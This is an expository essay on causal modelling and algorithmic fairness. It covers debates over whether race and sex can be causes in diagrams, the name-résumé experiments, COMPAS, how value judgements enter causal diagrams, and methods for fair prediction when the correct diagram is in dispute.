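*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains the idea with religion. Suppose an analyst wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome, and has data on who attends Sunday Mass and who believes in the resurrection of Christ. The analyst could draw the belief and the practice as either effects or causes of being Catholic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both diagrams are wrong, because the belief and the practice are part of what being Catholic is. Controlling for belief in the resurrection would therefore be an error, but a different one from the usual mistake of treating a mediator as a confounder.

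They call this relation constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window, but parts exist at the same time as the whole. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Taking away a hydrogen atom would not show how water behaves without it, because what remains is a hydroxide ion.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic. Their claim is about Catholicism as a category. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service, Catholicism would be a different religion, and other people might treat Catholics differently. But an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that this change would leave everything else about being Catholic unchanged.

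### The argument step by step

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument as a series of premises before trying to answer it. With one of their steps divided in two, it runs:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a diagram only if modularity holds, so that an analyst can change race without also changing the other variables except through its effects.
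3. Race is a social construct that consists partly of such things as names, schooling and work history.
4. Changing race therefore means changing some of these things too, and changing them affects what race is, so modularity fails.
5. Causal diagrams therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

Direct effects depend on the second premise, because an analyst can change sex while holding department fixed only if the two are distinct. Methods that sort paths into fair and unfair ones depend on this premise too, because they still switch race between black and white at the top of the diagram (Phenomenal World, 2019).

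The third premise is the most controversial. Many scholars agree that slavery, segregation and immigration law created America's racial categories, but that is a claim about where the categories came from. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two views of race that are compatible with that claim. On the "thin" view, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, although history explains why these matter. On the "thick" view, which the argument needs, social facts about a person are also part of their race.

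Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support their argument with the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. The rejection would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as suited only to the humanities. Having attached earlobes would then mean more than having ears of a certain shape. In the same way, they argue, sex discrimination is a special wrong because of the social patterns that causal diagrams separate from sex and label as its effects.

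The example explains well why the law protects people from sex discrimination but not earlobe discrimination, though it is less convincing about what sex is. Someone who holds the thin view could say that the earlobes are the same as before, and that discrimination against people who have them is worse because of what society now does to those people. The norms would then explain why the direct effect is wrong without being part of its cause.

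### Diagrams of what a category consists of

Kohler-Hausmann's own solution is to give up the first premise, at least in the causal-diagram sense of "causes". She considers discrimination a "thick ethical concept", a term the philosopher Bernard Williams used for words such as "coward" and "brutality", which both describe and judge. To apply such a word to the treatment of a racial group, people need to know what the society's racial categories consist of and have a moral view about how members of those categories should be treated.

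She illustrates this with an imaginary island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist could find out whether a cape makes people step aside, but would have to understand what being a Royal means on the island to recognise the behaviour as degrading.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category:

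| | Causal diagram | Constitutive diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a link | One thing brings about another | One thing is part of what another is |
| Timing | The cause comes first | Both exist at once |
| Typical question | How would admissions change if women applied to the same departments as men? | How would the meaning of being a woman change if women applied to the same departments as men? |

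They want analysts to agree on a constitutive diagram before debating which treatment is fair. But they don't provide one for sex or race, and they leave open how to decide whether a feature is part of a category. They also don't offer anything like the rules that turn a causal diagram into an estimate. Two people who disagree about whether neighbourhood is part of race would have no agreed way to settle it.

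### Department choice

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to Berkeley under the heading "Math is a male-y thing". They mean partly that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that decision-makers associate the subject with men. They think these facts are part of what sex means in our society, so asking how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics is asking about a world in which being a woman means something else.

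The objection counts against calculations that suppose women applied to departments in the same proportions as men. These calculations assume that Department A would still have admitted 82% of its female applicants, even with about 560 of them instead of the actual 108. With that many more women applying, the committee might have come to see female applicants differently.

The objection is much weaker against a comparison of the people who did apply. Department A admitted a larger share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, and we can ask why without imagining a different society. The committee may still have read a woman's application differently because few women applied, but that would be one way it responded to her sex.

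Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar criticism of VanderWeele and Robinson, who estimate how far a racial gap in health would shrink if black and white people had the same early circumstances. She asks why anyone should expect race to be related to health in the same way after such a large change. Her question is a good reason to distrust predictions about reforms on that scale, though a programme that helped a few hundred families would probably change the meaning of race very little.

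### The name experiments

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily or Greg, or a black-sounding one, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Mossé and colleagues report that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and that improving the résumé made more difference when the name sounded white.

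On the usual interpretation, the applicants differ only in race, so race must explain the gap. Kohler-Hausmann replies that an employer may not see identical résumés as equivalent. An employer who knows that many black neighbourhoods have had worse schools may think less of a high-school diploma when the applicant's name is Jamal. The researcher could give Jamal a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but that might lead the employer to make other assumptions about him. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a racially stratified society has no race-neutral way to present a credential.

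The finding about better résumés fits her argument, since the same improvement helped applicants with black-sounding names less than those with white-sounding names. But it would also fit the explanation that some employers stopped reading when they saw a black-sounding name.

Kohler-Hausmann still thinks such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks this evidence depends on the widely shared view that equal résumés deserve equal treatment, not on isolating race. The two sides can therefore agree that employers discriminated against Lakisha and Jamal.

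People are less likely to agree about discrimination when they dispute what equal treatment means. In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss prosecutors who know that black people run a higher risk of arrest. Suppose two suspects, one black and one white, have the same number of past arrests. A prosecutor may see that number as low for a black suspect and ordinary for a white one, and so charge the white suspect more often. Whether this is discrimination against white suspects depends on whether prosecutors may take the difference in risk into account, and giving the suspects identical files does not settle that.

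### Race as a bundle

One reply is Sen and Wasow's view of race as a "bundle of sticks", in which an experiment can change one element, such as name, dialect or neighbourhood, without changing the rest. Their approach treats race as a social construct and gives up on measuring the effect of race as a whole, so the name experiments would measure only the effect of the name.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor assumes each stick has the same effect whatever happens to the others. The name Jamal leads employers to make assumptions because of where black Americans live, how they are treated and what other people believe about them. Mossé and colleagues consider a version of this worry in which researchers send out so many résumés from people called Jamal that employers in a city change their minds about who has that name. They answer that most experiments are too small to do this, although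 a major change in policy might be large enough.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, objects instead that Sen and Wasow don't explain what makes something a stick in this bundle, so they can't say why changing a name tests for racial discrimination while changing some other detail does not. He also thinks a name can't be part of race, because employers use it as a clue to an applicant's race, and a clue is separate from what it indicates.

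### Signals of race

Weinberger builds his own account on this point. Race (C) affects a signal (S), such as a name, and the signal affects the outcome (Y), so the diagram is C → S → Y. The experimenter leaves race alone and changes the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant's race had been different:

Effect of race through the name = P(callback | do(name = Jamal)) − P(callback | do(name = Greg))

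An ordinary intervention would cut the link between race and name, and employers could then infer nothing about race from a name. The experiment works because the link still exists outside it. Employers know that most people called Jamal are black, and they don't know that a researcher picked this name at random.

The same account describes how Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial mix of drivers stopped by police during the day and at night. They assumed that officers could see a driver's race before a stop only in daylight. Darkness hid race from the officers without anyone changing a driver's apparent race.

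Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting to explain how race can be a social construct and still be distinct from its signals. Original paintings cost more than near-perfect forgeries only because people care about originality. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to its price, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The painting would still be an original, even if every buyer believed the listing. Weinberger thinks people in a society similarly treat race as a fact about a person that others can get wrong.

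Weinberger draws the debatable conclusion that an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking them for black has not discriminated against that applicant on the basis of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes for the opposite view, that the wrong lies in acting on the social meaning of race, whatever the victim's actual race. This second view seems better suited to the name experiments, because the applicants were fictitious and had no actual race.

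Weinberger also replies to the example of the Royals, arguing that giving a cape and stick to someone who is not a Royal would be a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently, even though it could not show why such treatment is wrong. He accuses Kohler-Hausmann of confusing what makes discrimination wrong with how to detect it. This is a strong reply, especially since she accepts the name experiments as evidence.

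Weinberger concedes that a researcher needs to know a lot about a society to choose which signals to change. Kohler-Hausmann describes an experiment in which a man and a woman go to job interviews in the same dress. The employer would be comparing a woman who follows the norms for her sex with a man who breaks them. Weinberger agrees that this is a bad test of sex discrimination, and that a researcher has to know those norms to see why.

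Sometimes the list of signals has no clear end. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man, so a fair test might also have to change the smile, and then every other gesture that people interpret according to gender. Weinberger thinks there may be no meaningful way to say how Clinton's gender affected the reaction to her. He adds that his method cannot separate the influence of race from that of class, because an experimenter must first decide which signals belong to race and which to class.

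Mossé and colleagues doubt that this reply answers the original argument. To protect modularity, Weinberger has to treat names, universities, income and anything else that might be part of race as signals of it. That seems to leave only appearance and ancestry as parts of race, which is the thin view. If so, he has avoided the problem by rejecting the third premise, which is no drawback for readers who already hold the thin view.

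### Race as a summary

Mossé and colleagues keep the thick view and instead reject the assumption that all the variables have to appear in the same diagram. In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. One diagram could explain this by the exact shade (crimson → pecking) and another by the general colour (red → pecking), and both would be correct. A diagram that included shade and colour as separate causes would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and keep it crimson.

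An alignment is a rule that connects the two diagrams by translating detailed values into general ones. Here it translates crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The alignment is causally consistent if it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes. For a repainted object, that means:

P(peck | do(shade = cyan)) = P(peck | do(colour = blue))

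The same has to hold for the other shades. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but not scarlet ones, the alignment would fail, because knowing that someone painted an object red would not be enough to predict whether the bird would peck at it.

Race takes the place of the general colour. The detailed diagram contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education, work history and so on, and the alignment states which combinations count as being black or white. Changing race always means changing some of these details, as changing red to blue always means changing the shade. Within each diagram, modularity can still hold. The name experiment then measures an effect of race if this equation is true:

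P(callback | do(race = white)) − P(callback | do(race = black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

Perfect consistency is a lot to ask of a social category, so Mossé and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which nearly all the detailed changes have effects close to their average. Two invented employers show the difference. The figures are changes in the callback rate, in percentage points:

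| Change to the application | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name to black-sounding name | −5 | −12 |
| Mostly white university to historically black one | −4 | −3 |
| Address in a mostly white district to one in a mostly black district | −6 | 0 |
| Average | −5 | −5 |

"Being black sets an applicant back about 5 points" is a fair summary for the first employer but would be misleading for the second, where the effect depends almost entirely on the name. Researchers can test whether race is a useful summary in this sense, but they may get different answers for employers, police forces and hospitals. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any believable alignment would work in all these settings.

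### Choosing the comparison

Mossé and colleagues concede that their framework still requires moral judgement. Someone has to decide which features belong in the alignment, how close to consistent is close enough, and which people to compare. They claim that researchers can now state the assumptions behind the name experiments precisely, so that critics can dispute them one at a time, but they do not claim to have defended those assumptions.

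One assumption is that the comparison is relevant. Greg's résumé may be typical of white applicants, while the same résumé with Jamal's name may describe a small, unusual group of black applicants. An experimenter can still defend the comparison by arguing that this group deserves the same response as similarly qualified white people. But even if employers treated the two résumés alike, they might still discriminate against black applicants with a more typical education.

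The framework also better explains the interview in which both applicants wear a dress. In a single diagram, holding clothes fixed while changing gender implies that clothes are not part of gender. With two diagrams, the researcher can treat clothes as part of gender and still hold them fixed, because the aim is to compare women who follow gender norms with men who break them. The value of the experiment then depends on whether that comparison matters.

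Justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed about a comparison of this kind in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the employer had discriminated on the basis of sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Mossé and colleagues can represent the view that sexual orientation is part of gender by dividing men and women into those who conform to gender norms and those who don't. Their framework clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle which comparison the law requires.

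Mossé and colleagues argue that constitutive explanations of discrimination are causal after all. They consider a girl called Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". We can ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. In the first case, Oona moves from one category to another while the alignment stays the same, and in the second, the alignment itself changes. Applied to race, these questions give two definitions of discrimination, and Mossé and colleagues don't choose between them.

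The second question is close to the one Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to ask, so the two sides may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But the second question is much harder to answer than the first. A university can use its records, or an experiment with invented applications, to study whether a woman would have had a better chance of admission as a man. To find out whether she would have had a better chance if nobody associated mathematics with men, the university would need to know how schools, applicants and admissions committees would behave in a society nobody has observed.

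## Does drawing a diagram make value judgements explicit?

Supporters of causal diagrams often claim for the method in general what Mossé and colleagues claim for their framework, that it makes assumptions easier to dispute. That could mean any of three things:

- Diagrams state causal assumptions openly, such as whether religion affects where people live.
- Diagrams state value judgements openly, such as whether an employer may favour applicants from good schools.
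- Diagrams keep the two apart, so that people can tell whether they disagree about facts or about fairness.

A diagram might state someone's causal beliefs clearly and contain no value judgements. It might also state those beliefs clearly even though the person's values influenced which arrows they drew, in which case facts and values would not be separate.

### From formulas to arrows

The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, of racial discrimination because its scores violated equalised odds. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated. As *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* explains, other researchers then proved that a score can't satisfy both conditions except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

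An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second reoffend. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk. In both groups, 80% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of the rest, so the label means the same thing for everyone. But among people who don't reoffend, the program labels 10 of 50 in the first group (20%) as high-risk, compared with 4 of 68 in the second (6%).

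Neither side can win this argument by calculating more statistics. If they drew diagrams, they would have to say why the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. One side might draw a path from race through police attention to rearrest, and the other might leave it out. Evidence about policing would then bear on the dispute.

Kilbertus and colleagues say this changes the question from which fairness criterion is right to what people are willing to assume about how the data arose. They also show that an analyst who accepts no causal route from race to a score gets a causal counterpart of demographic parity, while one who accepts only routes through the person's actual outcome gets a counterpart of equalised odds. Preferring one of these older formulas then becomes a statement about which effects of race are acceptable, and other people can disagree with that statement.

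Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot settle such questions by showing that two diagrams from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro can generate the same data. In the first, the protected attribute affects a qualification, the qualification affects the outcome, and the best score is the qualification. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects some other feature, and the best score combines that feature with the attribute. The two scores are equal for every person. If the analyst accepts the qualification as a fair reason for a gap, the score is fair on the first diagram and discriminatory on the second. Two auditors could therefore agree on every statistic and still reach opposite verdicts, and they could find the reason by comparing their diagrams.

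A diagram is also more informative than a list of control variables. The housing researcher and the sociologist could publish identical regressions of hiring on religion and district, and nobody could tell from the results that they disagreed about district's causal role. Their diagrams would show this disagreement in one arrow. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, by the four inventors of counterfactual fairness, argues that decisions about what to adjust for often rest on unstated causal reasoning, and that stating it has a basic benefit. They admit that nobody can fully verify the equations their method needs, but say that writing them down exposes the assumptions "openly to criticism".

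Plečko and Bareinboim's method provides the best support for the claim that diagrams keep facts and values apart. The analyst records the judgement about fairness outside the diagram, in the list of variables that count as a business necessity. Two people who disagree therefore need evidence about causes if their diagrams differ, and an argument about what an employer may do if their lists differ. This separation works well for people who have already agreed on which variables to draw.

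### What a reader can see

Suppose a firm defends its hiring with a diagram of three variables, race → education → hiring. A reader can see at once that the firm denies any effect of race on hiring except through education. Other decisions behind the drawing are harder to find:

| Decision | Example | Visible in the finished drawing? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an arrow | No direct arrow from race to hiring | Yes, as a gap between two named variables |
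| Leaving out a mechanism | Unequal access to good schools | No |
| Choosing whom the data cover | Only people who applied | Only if the diagram includes a variable for applying |
| Merging or splitting variables | "Education" covers both what people learned and where they studied | Only beside a more detailed drawing |
| Treating something as background | The firm's rule that applicants need a degree | No |
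| Calling a path fair | The firm thinks education is a good reason for the gap | Only if someone adds a label |

Readers can challenge some omissions from a diagram. Under the usual conventions, leaving out a two-headed arrow between education and hiring implies that they share no unrecorded cause. A statistician would recognise this assumption but would still have to think of a possible shared cause, as Kruskal did when he suggested that applicants' home state might matter at Berkeley.

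Other omissions break no rule. If race affects which schools people attend, and schools affect their education, a single arrow from race to education is still correct. But Zanna and colleagues worry that readers who don't see the schools in the diagram may take education for a personal achievement. Employment history can likewise look like a qualification, even if earlier employers discriminated or some applicants had more caring responsibilities than others.

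The question of who is in the data can disappear in the same way. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* imagines police records in which officers find drugs more often on people of one race. A diagram with an arrow from race to drugs fits the records. So does this one, in which race has no effect on who carries drugs:

Race → stopped by police ← unrecorded factors → drugs

The records cover only people whom officers stopped. Being stopped is a collider, so this selection could by itself produce the association between race and drugs. An analyst who draws only race and drugs assumes that it didn't, without having to mention the stops.

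Merging or splitting variables can change a result even when everyone agrees about causes. The philosopher Lily Hu gives the example of race and wages in Phenomenal World. Suppose, using invented numbers, that race lowers black workers' pay by an average of $6,000 a year, and that $4,000 of this arises because they more often work in low-paid segments of the labour market. An analyst who draws a single arrow from race to wages reports a direct effect of $6,000, while one who adds labour-market position as a mediator reports a direct effect of $2,000. Hu calls this an "invisible shift in the line between foreground and background".

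The total effect is $6,000 on both diagrams, so the shift matters only to people who measure discrimination by the direct effect. Many researchers do, but neither diagram would show that they had made this choice. Hu also asks what the direct effect is supposed to represent. The calculation gives only what remains after the analyst sets aside the effects of the named mediators, though social scientists commonly interpret it as racial animus, meaning hostility towards a group.

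Background conditions are things that analysts take for granted. Nobody includes oxygen in a diagram of how striking a match causes a fire, although there would be no fire without it. The firm's degree requirement can be left out for a similar reason, because every applicant faces the same rule and it does not vary in the firm's records. Yet the rule determines how much education affects hiring, and if the job doesn't need a degree, the rule is what a plaintiff would want to challenge. A diagram of one year's applicants to Duke Power, for example, would not show the diploma rule in Griggs.

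A plain diagram doesn't label paths as fair or unfair. The arrow from education to hiring looks the same whether or not the analyst considers degrees a fair reason to hire someone. In the scheme of Kilbertus and colleagues, a variable is "nothing more than a descendant of A" until someone decides to call it a proxy. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges this in discussing Berkeley. Accepting the path through department means assuming that applicants chose their departments freely, which the paper describes as a "judgement call" that many analysts would share.

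Analysts can add the labels by colouring the paths or publishing a list. Readers can then see the judgement but not the reason for it. For example, they can't tell whether the firm accepts the path through education because applicants chose how long to study, because the job requires it, or because the firm did not run the schools.

A diagram with every causal path labelled could still leave out a value judgement. On the sociologist's diagram, district affects both religion and hiring, so part of the gap between religions is spurious. The inventors of counterfactual fairness would not call that part unfair to the minority. They say that anyone who objects to it must be treating the common cause as another protected attribute. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts this with work by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, who call such a gap "spurious" discrimination. Both camps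 could accept the same diagram and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. The suggestion about protected attributes has the advantage that people must name what they object to. If the firm had to treat district as a protected attribute, majority applicants from the poorer district would be protected too.

### Do values influence the arrows?

Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, argues that values can enter before people have settled the facts. In the debate about alternative energy, Statham found that people's views about what ought to happen influence which variables they hold fixed, and so leave in the background of a causal model.

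For example, someone who thinks governments should not interfere in energy markets may take existing subsidies as given and leave them out of the diagram, while someone who regards subsidies as a proper policy tool will draw them as a cause that could change. The two may then disagree about whether renewable energy can replace fossil fuels, even if they have read the same studies. In extreme cases, Statham adds, people disagree about which causal structure ought to exist. Someone who wants an economy that uses far less energy, for instance, has little interest in how prices work in the present one.

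Disputes about hiring can go the same way. Someone who thinks employers may set whatever qualifications they like will take the degree requirement as given and look to schools and families for causes of the racial gap. Someone who thinks employers must justify their requirements will draw the degree requirement as a cause. A larger diagram could include everything either of them might want to change, but they would first have to notice what each had left out.

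Hu is more sceptical about methods that sort paths into fair and unfair ones. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), the example is Jamal, a black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 who applies for a job. To find out whether the employer treated him fairly, an analyst compares him with the applicant he would have been if he were white, after correcting for unfair effects of race on his grades. Hu offers three candidates, all called Greg:

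| White counterpart | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Same record as Jamal | Jamal's mostly black school | 3.70 |
| Adjusted for the racial gap at that school | Jamal's mostly black school | 3.90 |
| Adjusted for the national racial gap | A nearby, mostly white school | 3.82 |

If the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.8, it treats Jamal like the first Greg but worse than the other two. Hu argues that facts about causes can't settle which comparison is right, because the gap at the school and the national gap are equally real. In Hu's view, people first judge whether the outcomes are fair and then arrange the diagrams to match, changing the labels on the paths if the method gives a result they consider unfair. Hu therefore asks what the causal reasoning adds.

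A diagram still helps separate factual questions from moral ones. Whether Jamal would have attended the other school if he were white is a factual question about housing and school admissions, even if nobody can answer it with certainty for one pupil. The moral question is whether the employer should have to allow for that difference. Revising the labels after seeing the results can also be useful, because the reason for choosing a label applies to other cases too. An analyst who accepts the path through department at Berkeley because applicants chose freely must also accept the path through career breaks for that reason, or explain why the choices differ. Someone who judged each outcome separately would not have to do either.

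Hu's 2019 essay concedes that drawing a diagram might help public debate, and the later essay on direct effects describes diagrams as the most transparent way to set out causal inference. But the later essay also objects that they can make a moral dispute about which actions are discriminatory look like a scientific dispute about causes.

### Could the causal facts themselves depend on values?

Hu has since defended a stronger thesis in *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, it challenges the widespread view that causal relations have nothing normative about them. Hu argues that, for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends on moral and political matters. The argument centres on a puzzle about how experiments like the one with Greg's and Jamal's résumés can reveal what race or sex causes. In *Sex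 Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025), Hu argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused someone's treatment beg the question.

The justices' dispute in Bostock over which woman to compare with the dismissed gay man shows how that could happen. A judge who chose the majority's comparison because it reveals sex discrimination would have assumed what the court had to decide. If all such questions are like this, nobody can finish a causal diagram for race or sex before the moral argument begins, so the two can't be kept separate.

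The main reply is that values can guide which causal claims people make without making those claims true or false. McDonald defends a version of this reply in *Norms in Actual Causation*, starting from an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. Most participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem, but not that the assistant had, although both had taken a pen.

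McDonald explains this by saying that every claim about what caused an event assumes a set of alternatives to what happened. People tend to imagine a day on which everyone follows the rules, so the assistant takes a pen, the professor doesn't, and there is no problem. Compared with that day, the professor's action made the difference. But if we imagine a day on which only the professor takes a pen, the assistant's action made the difference too. Both causal claims are true, each relative to its own alternative. The rules explain why people are interested in one of them, but they don't affect how many pens would have been left.

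This is a good answer to the kind of disagreement Statham describes. Compared with a world where schools are equal and the firm keeps its degree requirement, unequal schooling causes part of the racial gap in hiring. Compared with a world where the firm drops the requirement and schools stay as they are, the requirement causes part of the gap. The two sides can accept both statements and argue openly about whether the schools or the requirement should change.

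McDonald also points out that a causal relation can be independent of what people think even if the things it connects depend on it. A national border exists only because people recognise it, but it still delays lorries. Race could likewise be a social status and still have effects that researchers can discover.

The reply answers Hu less completely. In Bostock, each comparison leads to a true causal statement, but the legal question is only whether the employer acted because of sex. That question has no answer until someone chooses a comparison, and the choice is at least partly moral. This supports the claim that values help determine which causal question people are asking, which is weaker than Hu's thesis. It does not show that values determine the answer once the question is clear.

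Which norms people hold is a separate question from which norms are right. If employers expect women to wear dresses and turn away those who don't, researchers can observe that expectation even if it is unjust. An effect can therefore depend on such expectations without depending on moral truth.

McDonald's argument is about the causes of single events, not diagrams of discrimination, so applying it to the general effects of race requires a further step. But the underlying problem is not limited to race or sex. Hu's *Making models up* (2025) starts from the problem that nearly all theories that define causes using models give different results when applied to different models of the same case.

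### Where the judgement goes

Zanna and colleagues conclude that causal methods relocate value judgements rather than remove them. With the older formulas, analysts had to choose which rates or errors should be equal. With causal methods, they also have to decide which mechanisms to represent, how to interpret the variables, which paths to permit and which rival diagrams to take seriously.

Moving a judgement can help or hurt, depending on where it ends up. A disagreement about the arrow from religion to district is easier to investigate than one about equalised odds. But a demand for equal hiring rates is simple enough for anyone to understand and reject. If the same judgement is instead made by leaving unequal schools off the diagram, an applicant who reads the diagram may never learn that anyone made it.

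Technical language can have the same effect. Hu argues in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* that the dispute over police records mixed empirical and moral reasoning, and that such reasoning often gets recast as argument about method. The two sides wrote mostly about sampling and adjustment, but whether to study officers, prosecutors or the whole path from street to court also depends on whom one wants to hold responsible. The Harvard experts' argument about omitted variable bias was also partly about whether the university should answer for what teachers wrote in their letters.

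Zanna and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in disputes about a diagram. People may be unsure whether there is a hidden common cause, unsure which way an arrow points, or divided over whether a path is fair. Better data might settle whether there is a hidden cause, and sometimes which way the arrow points, but not the moral disagreement. If an analyst reports all three as "model uncertainty", readers can't tell the moral disagreement from the factual ones, and the main advantage of drawing a diagram is lost.

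People also tend to drop the qualifications when they pass results on. A careful statement such as "We found no path from race to salary with these variables and this method" may reach a company's board as "race does not affect salary". Zanna and colleagues use the term "causal authority" for the weight that institutions give to a causal explanation, and warn that it can exceed what the evidence supports. Asking more people to check the diagram may help, since people who have experienced discrimination often know about informal practices that no official dataset records. But they also need the standing to challenge the diagram, which disclosure alone doesn't give them.

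Zanna and colleagues point out that institutions may play down uncertainty when certainty would help to get a system approved, and emphasise it when doubt gives them a reason to delay a remedy. A firm could call its diagram well established when the direct effect of race comes out at zero, and call the same diagram speculative when someone uses it to show that the degree requirement excludes people.

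## What can be done when the diagram stays in dispute?

Suppose no record survives of how landlords in the richer district treated minority families. The housing researcher and the sociologist may then never settle which way the arrow between religion and district points, but the firm still has to score its next applicants. Researchers have proposed four ways to proceed:

- Build a predictor that is roughly fair on every diagram under consideration.
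- Report how far a finding moves as analysts relax its assumptions.
- Measure how much the rival diagrams disagree, and leave the disagreement standing.
- Limit what an institution may claim on the strength of a disputed diagram.

### Satisfying several diagrams at once

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, relax counterfactual fairness. They let a person's prediction change by up to a small amount, ε, when the person's group changes, but they apply this limit to several causal models at once. Each model consists of a diagram and its equations. The procedure has four steps:

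1. Fit every candidate model to the data.
2. For each person, calculate what their record would have been in the other group according to each model.
3. Train a predictor to minimise: average prediction error + λ × total unfairness.
4. Choose the smallest λ that keeps the predictions within the limit.

To get the total unfairness, they average the following penalty over all the people for each model, then add up the models:

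Penalty = max(0, |actual prediction − prediction in the other group| − ε)

A change smaller than ε incurs no penalty. For models that give a range of possible counterfactuals, the change must stay within ε with a chosen probability.

The table illustrates this with the firm's scores, again assuming that belonging to the minority lowers a person's district value by 0.4 if district is a mediator. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the scores and the firm's past hiring rates.

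| Score | Majority: richer, poorer district | Minority: richer, poorer district | Effect of minority membership, district as mediator | Effect, district as confounder | Distance from past rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over religion | 55, 25 | 55, 25 | −12 | 0 | 5 |
| Compared within each religion | 49, 19 | 61, 31 | 0 | +12 | 11 |
| Halfway between those two | 52, 22 | 58, 28 | −6 | +6 | 8 |
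| Same for all | 43, 43 | 43, 43 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

All four scores add r points for minority applicants and d points for the richer district. The sociologist's diagram requires r = 0, and the housing researcher's requires r = 0.4 × d. Only r = 0 and d = 0 satisfy both, so exact fairness under both diagrams means giving everyone the same score. If the firm allows a change of 6 points, the halfway score is the most accurate score of this form that passes under both diagrams.

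Accuracy tends to fall as models are added because each one adds conditions and removes none. The best predictor that meets the longer list can't fit the training data better than the best one that meets the shorter list. Russell and colleagues point out that, in the limit, only constant predictions are exactly fair on every model. They did not measure the loss from adding models, since their experiments on law students' grades and the COMPAS data used two models each. In both, predictions became more accurate as the limit on unfairness was loosened. For the firm, though, "accuracy" means agreement with interviewers who penalised the minority, so the correction is meant to cause part of the loss.

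The method also depends on who draws up the list of models. NIPS, a machine-learning conference, published its reviews of *When Worlds Collide* (2017). One reviewer objected that the method needs a finite list of fully specified models, including equations that discovery algorithms don't provide. Another noted that it offers no way to weigh the models. This is a serious weakness, because anyone who gets an extreme model onto the list can push the predictor towards treating everybody alike.

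Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, derives the alternatives from data instead. An algorithm first draws a partly directed diagram of groups of variables, which takes fewer statistical tests than a diagram of every variable. The method then lists the possible sets of causes of the protected attribute, estimates the attribute's effect on the predictions using each set, and penalises the largest effect. At the firm, either district causes religion or nothing in the records does. For the score averaged over religion, religion's estimated effect is zero in the first case and 12 points in the second, so the method would penalise the 12-point effect.

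Chikahara tested the method on datasets of census incomes (Adult), loans (German Credit) and online students (OULAD). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a model with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

| Dataset | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected | Unfairness, uncorrected | Unfairness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
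| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| OULAD | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

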